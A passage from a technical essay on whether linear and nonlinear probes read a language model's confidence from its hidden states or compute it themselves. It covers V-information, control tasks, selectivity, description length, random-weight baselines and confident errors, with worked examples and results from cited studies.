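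Randomly sampling words lowers the limit on how well a probe can predict whether an answer will be right, but it gives the hidden state no advantage over the question. If the model gets a question right on 70% of tries, 0.88 bits of uncertainty about any single try remain before it answers, whether the probe uses the question or the hidden state. Once the model has answered, an unlimited probe can judge correctness from the question, the answer and an answer key. It doesn't need the model's weights, because "Kiel is in Bavaria" is wrong whichever model wrote it.

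The hidden state can carry more information about the grade than the question does if the model varies. For example, one model might always answer a set of questions correctly and another always incorrectly, with a coin toss deciding which model answers. The question then carries no information about the grade, but a hidden state that reveals which model produced it carries one bit. That bit need not be confidence, since the two models' hidden states may differ in many ways. However, researchers usually train a correctness probe on one model.

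Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probes, applied before the model had written anything, predicted its success better than baselines that had no access to its activations. For a fixed model, this advantage cannot come from extra information in the activations, so they must hold the information in a form that a simple predictor can use more easily.

### Information for a limited observer

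*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* illustrates the difference between containing information and making it easy to extract by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file as rows of characters. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let someone on the savannah recognize the lion in time. The paper also reports results for linear probes trained on successive layers of ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. The probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest layer tested, although no layer can add information about what the image shows.

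Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that can increase in this way. They limit the observer to a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about Y, given X, is the smallest average penalty that any member f of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

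The *V-information* from X to Y is the reduction in uncertainty that X makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the smallest penalty that predictors in V can reach without X. The family must allow its members to ignore X, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. It has almost no V-information for an observer who can read but not decrypt, and decrypting it creates some. The data-processing inequality holds for mutual information because an unlimited observer could do any processing unaided. A linear probe cannot do what a stack of nonlinear layers does, so it may extract more information after those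 layers than before them.

Training an ordinary correctness probe already estimates V-information. In the ten-answer example, the 0.12 bits are an estimate of the hidden state's V-information for linear probes. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently simple families, the estimation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used V-information to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the proof and conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. A code that gave every sentence its own whole number would have the same mutual information with any label as BERT's hidden states do, but the label is easier to extract from the hidden states. They also replace the control function with a comparison between two probes. One probe receives only a baseline, such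 as the identity of a word, and the other receives both the baseline and the hidden state, so the difference in their performance measures what the hidden state adds. In the language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers, but this method showed that only the part already available from the word itself was fading. A researcher could similarly give one probe the topic of a question, and another the topic and the hidden state, to see what the hidden state adds about correctness.

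All these results depend on the choice of V, which the theory does not determine. Choosing the simplest possible probe does not solve the problem. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that when only simplicity counted, the best representation for word-level grammar tasks was a list with a 1 in the position for the current word and 0 everywhere else, which beat BERT. Usable information can also increase without training the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* found that random layers in a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits cut the linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

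V-information also does not distinguish confidence from other cues that predict correctness. In the previous section's example of American and German states, a linear probe can extract 0.19 bits about correctness from a hidden state that encodes only the topic.

### A limited number of labels

V-information describes the best predictor in a family, which a researcher with a finite set of graded answers may never find. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, therefore limit the number of examples instead. They treat the probe as an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on N labelled examples, d_N. The *Bayesian mutual information* is

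I(R → T | d_N) = H(T | d_N) − H(T | R, d_N)

where each H is the average penalty, on new cases, of the predictions the agent makes after those N examples. With no examples, their probes start at zero. With ever more examples, the quantity approaches mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the true relationship, and V-information otherwise.

Processing can increase this quantity even when it is easy to reverse. The proof uses a count whose average the agent doesn't know and an outcome that depends on how far the count is above that average. Subtracting the average from the count loses no information, but the agent then makes better predictions from the same examples because it no longer has to estimate the average. Similarly, suppose a model's chance of being right depends on how familiar a name is compared with the average name in the question set. If the hidden state already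 encodes this comparison, the probe doesn't have to learn the average from grades.

Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. When Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes to label grammatical relations in English from very few examples, the hidden states of BERT and two similar models made the predictions worse than using no hidden state, because the probes overfitted. FastText's vectors still helped. The same could happen to correctness probes. Kale had 1,080 training questions in each domain, and a linear probe often has several thousand parameters. A low score may mean that the probe was trained on too few grades, not that the information was missing or in a nonlinear form. Selectivity and description length, which the next section covers, account for the probe's capacity in other ways.

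### Two bits and a comparison

Suppose a model learned German geography from German texts and American geography from English ones. It answers correctly when the language of the question matches the country, and wrongly otherwise. Its hidden state has an entry a, +1 for questions in German and −1 for questions in English, and an entry b, +1 for questions about Germany and −1 for questions about the United States. The four combinations are equally common. A linear probe computes the sum w₁a + w₂b + c before applying the sigmoid.

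| Language, country | a | b | Answer | Linear probe's sum | Size of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | +1 | +1 | right | c + w₁ + w₂ | 2 |
| German, United States | +1 | −1 | wrong | c + w₁ − w₂ | 0 |
| English, Germany | −1 | +1 | wrong | c − w₁ + w₂ | 0 |
| English, United States | −1 | −1 | right | c − w₁ − w₂ | 2 |

Neither entry alone predicts whether the answer is correct, since the model gets half the German questions and half the English ones right. Together the two entries determine correctness, so the mutual information between the hidden state and correctness is 1 bit.

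A linear probe extracts none of this information. For any weights, the sums for the two right answers average c, and so do the sums for the two wrong ones. Weights that raise the score of one right answer lower the score of the other, and the average penalty rises because the penalty grows faster the further a score moves in the wrong direction. The best linear probe therefore gives every question 0.5, with a penalty of 1 bit, so the V-information is 0. The AUROC is 0.5 for any weights. Accuracy is misleading here because a probe that labels only the first row "right" classifies three of the four cases correctly.

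A small nonlinear probe can extract the whole bit. It needs two hidden units, one computing max(0, a + b) and the other max(0, −a − b). Their outputs sum to |a + b|, which is 2 when the entries match and 0 when they don't. If the probe subtracts 1 from this sum, multiplies by 5 and applies the sigmoid, it assigns a confidence of 0.993 to right answers and 0.007 to wrong ones, for an average penalty of 0.01 bits. A larger multiplier brings the penalty as close to zero as desired.

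Now suppose the model's own layers multiply the two entries and store the result as a third entry, m = ab. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but a linear probe can now extract all of it by putting its weight on m. The probe is reading, because the model has already compared the language with the country and the probe only converts the result into a probability. Without m, the nonlinear probe is computing, because the hidden state contains the language and the country but not the result of comparing them. The two probes can give identical scores, so calibration and AUROC cannot distinguish these cases, but trying a linear probe on both hidden states can. Even if m is absent at this layer, a later layer might still compare a and b and store the result.

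*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified language model. A statement is true if its last word is the one that belongs with its subject. The paper proves that no linear probe can separate true from false statements before layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector. If true and false statements produce vectors of different lengths, dividing each vector by its length makes them linearly separable, because a component that was the same in every vector now differs between true and false statements.

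However, success with a linear probe does not show that the model made the comparison for any purpose. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained the word "not". From the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe could detect whether a statement had exactly one of two features, the prefix "Alice:" and the word "not". This is the same kind of comparison as in the two-bit example, and the model has no obvious use for it. Marks could no longer decode it after shuffling the model's weights, so it depended on something the model had learned. But a reader who tried a similar test on another model got at most 75% accuracy, which a linear probe can reach without any stored comparison.

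Readers offered interference as one explanation. If a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, the difference leaves a trace that a linear probe can detect. In a small artificial network, *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that such comparisons between features were linearly decodable but required much larger probe weights than the simple features did. The usual penalty on large weights therefore makes probes favor simple features when those predict the label equally well. In the two-bit example, the simple features don't predict the label at all, so a linear probe trained on the grades would rely on the trace even if no later layer used it.

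## Control tasks, selectivity and the capacity of the probe

Premise 2 is that a probe is too weak to work out by itself which answers are right, so the model's layers must have done the difficult part. But a probe can do some work itself, either by memorising (storing a separate response for each kind of input it meets in training) or by computing (combining information that the hidden state holds separately). *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for memorising that many later papers have used. The test is much better suited to grammar, which it was designed for, than to confidence.

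### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word of a text with one of 45 tags, such as adjective or plural noun. The control task uses the same text and tags, but they drew one tag at random for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "pizza" was assigned the preposition tag, it is labelled a preposition in every sentence of both the training and test data. They drew common tags more often than rare ones, as in the real data, so that guessing would work about equally well on both tasks.

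A language model cannot have learned these tags, because a random draw produced them after its training. But a hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to, so a probe with enough capacity can memorise a tag for each word and then do well on new sentences. For words that never came up in training, it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

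A selective probe does well on the real tags and badly on the random ones. The table shows some of their results on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
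| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but more than 20 points more accurate on the random tags. Its lead on the real task may therefore come from its own capacity and not from additional information in ELMo. The linear probe can also memorise, since it got 71% of the random tags right.

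Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 nearly quadrupled selectivity and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. A penalty on large weights also worked, at the right strength. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on a harder task, finding which other word each word depends on grammatically. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It made the linear probe more selective but slightly lowered the selectivity of the larger probes for parts of speech. Stopping training early made little difference on that task.

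### Why a good fit to the training data proves nothing

A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers. Suppose it has 4,097 training questions, and a coin toss has decided each grade. To fit them, it needs weights that satisfy

**w**·**h**ᵢ + b = zᵢ, for i = 1, …, 4,097

where zᵢ is 5 for a question with the grade "right" and −5 for one with the grade "wrong". These are 4,097 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. If the hidden states are in general position, which here means that no flat surface of 4,095 dimensions contains them all, the equations have exactly one solution, whatever the grades. The probe then gives 0.993 to every "right" and 0.007 to every "wrong", although there was nothing to learn.

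The same thing happens on a sheet of paper, where a line has two weights and a constant. A line can separate three points that are not in a row under all eight labellings. With four points at the corners of a square, it can separate them under 14 of the 16 labellings. The exceptions are the comparison in the previous section's two-bit example and its reverse. In 4,096 dimensions, the probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels declines slowly as points are added, and with 8,194 points it can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

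Correctness probes often have less data than this. Kale's training sets, for example, were small enough for a linear probe on 4,096 activations to fit any set of grades perfectly. Only testing the probe on questions outside the training set can show that it has found a regularity. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which trained 1,272 probes, reports a "memorization fraction" of 0.72. This means that in most cases where a probe had learned something on its training set, researchers without a control task would have wrongly claimed that the model encoded it.

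### Each question appears only once

Control tasks can also test a correctness probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a set of visual questions a random answer letter and retrained the probe.

This version lacks the repetition that the original relies on. Hewitt and Liang's control measures memorising because words recur, so a probe can use what it memorised about "pizza" in training when it sees the word again in the test. A question normally appears only once, in either the training set or the test set. If a coin toss grades each question, the grades in the test set are independent of everything in the probe's training, and the probe's expected AUROC is 0.5, whether it is linear or has a billion parameters. Selectivity is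 then the real AUROC minus 0.5, which adds no information about the probe beyond the real AUROC itself.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models, with between 90 million and 32 billion parameters, to sort the evidence supplied with a question into three classes. With real labels, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, it was between 0.326 and 0.341 for every model, about what guessing among three classes gives. The paper concludes that its probes depend on meaningful labels and do not simply separate arbitrary classes. They do depend on the labels, but a probe that computed the classes itself, instead of reading them from the language model, would have produced the same accuracies.

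The difference matters most when a powerful probe and a weak one disagree. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions from its hidden states partway through its working. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, against 25% for guessing among four options. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give the hidden state at each position, was right 88% of the time. With random labels, the attention probe's accuracy fell to 28%, and the paper used this comparison to check that the probe was not learning the task on its own. But with random labels, accuracy on new questions would be near chance whether the probe found an answer that the model had already settled on or pieced one together from many positions, so the comparison does not show which it did.

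Shuffled labels can still reveal mistakes in an experiment. If a researcher collects several answers to each question and answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, a random grade fixed for each question will appear in both too, and the control score will rise above chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffling only to check that labels and hidden states are associated at all. It tests for easier explanations separately, by training one probe on the hidden states reduced to 64 random combinations and another on short strings of letters from the text.

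### Controls for position

A control task can test whether a correctness probe memorises only if the random labels belong to something that recurs. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used the position of a token in the model's written working. They gave the open models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions from 25 reasoning tasks, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then replaced the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt with a hidden state from the same layer of the step-by-step run. They labelled the inserted state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and "failed" otherwise.

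A linear probe trained to predict this label from the hidden state alone reached a mean AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen on held-out questions. The label records the effect of moving a hidden state, not whether the model's own answer was right, but the problem of controlling for cues is the same.

Hidden states from early in the working recover the answer more often than later ones. Suppose half the hidden states come from the 10th token, where 40% recover the answer, and half from the 100th, where 10% do. A probe that detects only the position will output 0.4 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. The probe would look fairly good even though it can't distinguish between hidden states at the same position.

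Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two sets of altered labels:

- The *origin control* gives every position one random label, the same for all questions. Every chain of reasoning has a 10th token, so this label recurs in the test set, and a probe can predict it by detecting the position. The control probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen, which leaves a selectivity of 0.221 and 0.197.
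- The *within-position control* takes the real labels at each position and shuffles them among the questions. Each position keeps its success rate, so in the example above the AUROC of 0.70 would survive the shuffle. The actual control probes reached only 0.552 and 0.532, and selectivity was 0.284 and 0.263.

The origin control measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions, and the within-position control measures how much position helps. Position helped little, and within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes (one per task and model). However, selectivity was only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real AUROC was 0.52.

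*Refit the Probe* (2026) ran a similar check by swapping whole label sequences between inputs, which also preserves the frequency of each label at each position. On a task about nested brackets, the control probes scored 24%, the most that position alone allows, while the real probes scored 100%.

But the within-position shuffle removes both the link to the individual hidden state and any tendency for the model to recover at every position on easy questions. A probe that detected easy questions would therefore have high within-position selectivity. A researcher could test for this by shuffling each question's labels among its positions, which preserves the question's success rate.

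### Controls for topic and entity

In the data for an ordinary correctness probe, topics, people and places recur across questions. Take the earlier example of American and German states, in which the hidden state encodes only the topic and the probe has an AUROC of 0.75. The usual control assigns each question a random grade. A probe trained on these grades has an AUROC of 0.50, so selectivity is 0.25, which looks like evidence for premise 2. If the researcher instead shuffles the real grades within each topic, separately in the training and test sets, the success rates stay at 80% for American states and 30% for German ones. The control probe then also reaches 0.75, and selectivity is zero. This is correct, because the original probe has learned only how often the model is right on each topic.

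A control in the style of the original would give each topic or entity one random grade. With hundreds of entities, it would show how well the probe can memorise a grade for each. If the probe can do that easily, it could also have memorised the model's real record on Napoleon or Kiel. Neither control covers a cue the researcher has not thought of, and both need several questions for each topic or entity. A direct comparison with predictors of difficulty, described in a later section, does not need topics or entities to recur.

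### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed to measure the effort behind a probe's accuracy instead of tuning the probe against a control. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total is

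L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels gives to the next block. A rule that the probe can learn from a few examples makes the code short. If the probe needs most of the data to reach the same final accuracy, the code is long.

Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks with a large probe. At ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones, while the code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. At the layer below, which holds word vectors without context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was still much longer (302 kilobits, compared with 173). At that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of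 the ten probe sizes tested, but the code was never longer for the real tags. A second method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave consistent results. It also pruned the probe at the first layer to 55 and 35 hidden units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Description length also works when questions don't recur, since it needs no random labels. But any simple regularity shortens the code. In the example of the American and German states, a thousand grades would take 1,000 bits without a probe. With a probe that predicts the two success rates, they take about 802 bits, plus a small number to learn the rates from the first few dozen answers. That is close to the shortest code possible using the topic, even though nothing in the model represents confidence. The method can therefore show that a probe did not have to learn much, but not that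 the model had already computed confidence.

### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues, in *Pareto Probing*, point out that methods based on the number of bits needed to encode a probe's weights depend on prior assumptions about which weights are likely, and that a researcher can choose these assumptions to favour almost any probe. They prefer to show the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. For each set of hidden states, they trained many probes, plotted their accuracy against their complexity, and kept only those that no other probe beat on both. A set of hidden states is better if its curve of best probes lies higher. One of their complexity measures is an experimental version of the counting argument, in which they shuffle the labels and record how many the probe can fit in its own training set. Unlike a control task, which scores the probe on test data, this measure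 uses training data, and it works for data that never recur.

The simple probes identified parts of speech about as well as the complex ones. Looking words up in a dictionary built from the training labels already gave 86% accuracy in English, so this task could show little of what BERT adds. In recovering the grammatical structure of whole English sentences, BERT scored 0.57 on Pimentel and colleagues' summary of the curve, while fastText, whose vectors ignore context, scored 0.40. They concluded that researchers need harder tasks, on which a lookup fails. In confidence research, the equivalent of the dictionary is a list of the model's success rates by topic. If this list already predicts correctness well on a set of questions, that set is a poor test of a probe.

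Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, also objects to reading a probe's score on its own, and places it between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs predicts, and the ceiling is what the full input predicts. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, then changed the data. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest possible score fell too, and the probe reached 78% of it before the change and 82% after. The lower score alone therefore doesn't show that the representation got worse. Selectivity isn't measured against a highest possible value, so a selectivity of 0.26 may be most of what was possible on one set of questions and a small part of it on another.

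### Hidden states from random weights

Another check keeps the labels but replaces the language model with a copy that has random weights. If the probe does as well on the copy, its accuracy doesn't depend on anything the model learned. Probes on such copies do surprisingly well at grammar. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors, replaced everything above them with random matrices, and still got 95.7% accuracy on parts of speech, against 97.8% for the trained model. Code length separated the two models more clearly, at 294 kilobits for the random one and 192 for the trained one.

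*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions, because they had not corrected for the number of places they had looked. The paper recommends testing every result against randomised networks, and adds that passing this test is a low bar.

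Probes for truth easily pass the random-weights control. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes cannot construct a truth direction by themselves. The result does show that the probes did not learn all they needed about animals from the labels. But what they found in the trained model could be truth or merely whether a sentence pairs words that belong together.

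For a correctness probe, the grades would still come from the trained model, and only the hidden states would come from the random copy. Those hidden states depend on the words of the question, so a probe can learn from them which words tend to go with wrong answers. A score well above 0.5 on the random copy would show how well a probe can predict the grades from words alone. A much higher score on the trained model would show that training made something useful easier to extract, but that could be the question's topic, which also becomes easier to extract with training.

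### The control score depends on the hidden states too

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that a control task, which is meant to measure the probe, also measures the hidden states. They compared ordinary probes on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a method that has no external classifier. This method learns a string of artificial tokens that make GPT-2 itself output the tag when they are placed before the text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

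| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Prompting is the worst method by selectivity on the trained model, with 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, but the best by the random-weight baseline. On a random network it gets 13.1% of the real tags right, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn very little on its own. Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that the hidden state contributes nothing to predicting random labels. Under that assumption, replacing the trained weights with random ones should not change accuracy on the random tags, but the linear probe's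 accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, although its capacity had not changed. It fell because the tags are assigned to words, and the trained model makes words easier to tell apart.

The same assumption appears in a defence of control tasks. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, write a probe's average penalty as

penalty = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low penalty can therefore come from an informative hidden state or from a probe that has learned the task well, which supports Hewitt and Liang's worry. Zhu and Rudzicz then argue that subtracting the penalty on the control task cancels most of the probe's part, and that control functions, which alter the hidden states instead of the labels, have nearly the same error. But their derivation treats the random labels as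 independent of the hidden state, which is not true of labels that belong to words. Their experiments are not strong support either. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two approaches was between 0.09 and 0.16. They call this high agreement because accuracy and penalty, used as two measures of the same approach, correlated no better.

Hewitt and Liang had seen that the control score changes with the hidden states, and they used this to interpret a difference between layers. A linear probe predicted 71.2% of the random tags correctly from ELMo's first layer but 65.2% from its second, where word identity is harder to extract. They suggested that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy on the real tags might come from word identity and not from a better representation of grammar. Because the control score depends on the hidden states, selectivity is harder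 to compare across layers or models. With a topic control, for example, a correctness probe could look less selective at one layer only because topics are easier to extract there.

### Adding up cues

Correctness probes rarely need much capacity. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and multilayer probes on 12 combinations of model and question set, and their AUROC never differed by more than 0.01. So the successful probes did not rely on complicated combinations of activations. But a linear probe still combines activations, in a weighted sum whose weights are fitted in training.

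Suppose a hidden state has three entries, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 when the question contains a rare name, the second when it asks for a date, and the third when it needs two facts. All eight combinations are equally common. Each cue lowers the model's chance of answering correctly, which is sigmoid(2 − 1.5 × rare name − date − two facts). A linear probe will learn these weights from grades of the model's answers.

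| Cues present | Probe's sum | Probe's score and actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 |
| Date only, or two facts only | 1 | 0.73 |
| Rare name only | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Date and two facts | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rare name and one other | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| All three | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The probe has zero calibration error and an AUROC of 0.75. Suppose the network uses each entry for a separate purpose. The rare-name entry affects how later layers look up the name, the date entry makes them produce a number, and the two-facts entry makes them attend to an earlier part of the question. No quantity in the network is low for hard questions and high for easy ones. Only the probe adds the three entries together, using weights it learned from hidden states and grades.

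This probe would pass every test of capacity. It is linear, it does well on new questions, its description is short, and a hidden layer would not improve it. It would also beat a random-weight baseline if the network learned to recognise rare names and two-step questions during training. Shuffling the grades among questions that match on all three cues would show that the probe relies on those cues, because the control probe would also reach 0.75. But a researcher would have to know the cues already to run this test.

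Stricter limits on the probe do not help much in telling whether it reads confidence from the model or computes it. Hewitt and Liang could restrict the rank of a probe with 45 outputs, but a correctness probe has one output, so its rank is already 1. A researcher could instead give the probe only a few activations. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), however, probes given random subsets of a few hundred neurons detected false medical answers almost as well as probes given a whole layer. Either a confidence signal spread over many neurons or a large number of weak cues would produce this result.

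Inspecting the weights doesn't reliably reveal the cues either. An activation may have a large weight only because it cancels noise in another. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared their probes' weights with the average difference between recovering and failed hidden states, and found that the two pointed in quite different directions, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.3 or less, where 1 would mean the same direction.

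In the two-bit example, a linear probe failed until the model's layers had compared the entries, so its success showed something about what those layers had done. But a linear probe can add entries without the model's help. If the model also computed the total and stored it as a fourth entry that later layers used for hedging, a probe that put all its weight on that entry could give exactly the same scores as one that added the other entries itself. Both probes would be linear, so no measure of capacity would distinguish the one that reads the model's confidence from the one that does the addition.

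## What the probe takes from its training labels

A linear probe can add up cues, but it learns the weights for the sum from its training labels. Premise 3 of the argument uses these labels as a proxy for how sure the model was. This works if the model is right exactly when it is sure, but fails when the model is sure and wrong.

### Confident errors

When a model is confidently wrong, a probe's score can't both predict correctness perfectly and report the model's confidence faithfully. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", and is as confident as it is in its surest correct answers. A perfect correctness probe would score this answer near 0, but a faithful reading of the model's confidence would be near 1.

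The conflict limits how well a confidence reading can predict correctness. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and is either sure or unsure of each.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 50 | 10 |
| Unsure | 10 | 30 |

A probe that detects only whether the model is sure will learn to output 0.83 for the sure answers and 0.25 for the unsure ones. It has zero calibration error and an AUROC of 0.79, the best that any probe using confidence alone can do on these answers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 must also be separating right from wrong among the 60 answers that the model is equally sure of. A probe that is better at detecting confident errors is therefore a worse measure of the model's confidence.

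Someone could still argue that such a probe reads its score from the model, but only by supposing that the model holds a sign, separate from its confidence, that the answer is wrong. For example, the model might have stored Honolulu as Obama's birthplace and still answer "Chicago" because it associates him so strongly with that city. A probe could then detect the conflict between the stored birthplace and the answer.

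In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the source of the Obama example, Cheang, Chan and colleagues found little trace of such a sign. They gave two open models 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they attributed the error to something the model associates with that person. Otherwise, they treated the answer as more or less a guess. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 association errors and 7,381 guesses, and gave 3,506 right answers.

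The table shows how well three scores separate each kind of error from right answers, as AUROC.

| Score | Association errors, Llama | Association errors, Mistral | Guesses, Llama | Guesses, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

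The probability of the answer token is a crude but direct measure of the model's confidence. It does not separate association errors from right answers at all, so these are confident errors. The probe does somewhat better, so it must use something besides this confidence. That could be a faint sign of the error, but the way the researchers sorted the errors allows a less interesting explanation. Every association error depends on the person's name more than the average right answer does, while many right answers fall below that average. A probe that detected only the strength of this dependence could therefore separate some of the errors from the right answers without any information about which answers were true.

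Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach Llama to refuse the questions it got wrong while still answering those it got right. After training on guesses, it refused 82% of new questions that had led it to guess, but after training on association errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors. Fine-tuning can change the whole model, so it should have been able to use a clear sign of error if one existed. The training was short, though, with 1,000 examples of errors and a single pass through the data.

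These experiments did not check whether the model had the right answer stored. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested this with trivia questions on three open models. They drew six answers to each question and counted the answer as known if all six were right. They then asked the known questions again with a different opening to the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B normally answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate" it chose the Arctic fox. Changes like this produced errors on about 4% to 14% of the known questions.

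Simhi and colleagues measured how sure the models were of these errors using the probability of the first answer token, its margin over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, and it is low when most of them mean the same thing. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated errors from right answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions still counted as certain, depending on the model, the question set and the measure.

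A sign of error is more plausible here, because the model can still produce the right answer. When the researchers added a vector to the hidden states that pointed from wrong answers towards right ones, they corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions, but only 5% to 7% on questions the models had never got right. Linear probes also caught confident errors almost as well as errors in general, whereas methods based on the model's certainty caught far fewer confident errors. The score for confident errors counts only the share that a method flags, so a method that flagged every answer would get a perfect score. But the probes also did well on ordinary accuracy, which such a method would not.

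Simhi and colleagues trained the probe that caught more confident errors than the others, using a set of examples in which they had raised the share of such errors to 65%. This mix makes the probe better at detecting errors, but it also teaches the probe to give low scores to answers the model is sure of, so its scores are a worse measure of the model's confidence.

The two studies are compatible. When a model gives a wrong answer but can produce the right one under another prompt, its hidden state may contain some sign of the conflict. When the model has only a misleading association, the hidden state contains little for a probe to detect. Even in the first case, the probe reads only a sign that something is wrong with the answer, which the model gives without apparent doubt.

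### What different labels make the probe estimate

A researcher who wants to measure confidence doesn't have to train on graded answers. Suppose the researcher draws ten answers to each of four questions. The table gives the label each question would get under three schemes. Agreement is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one.

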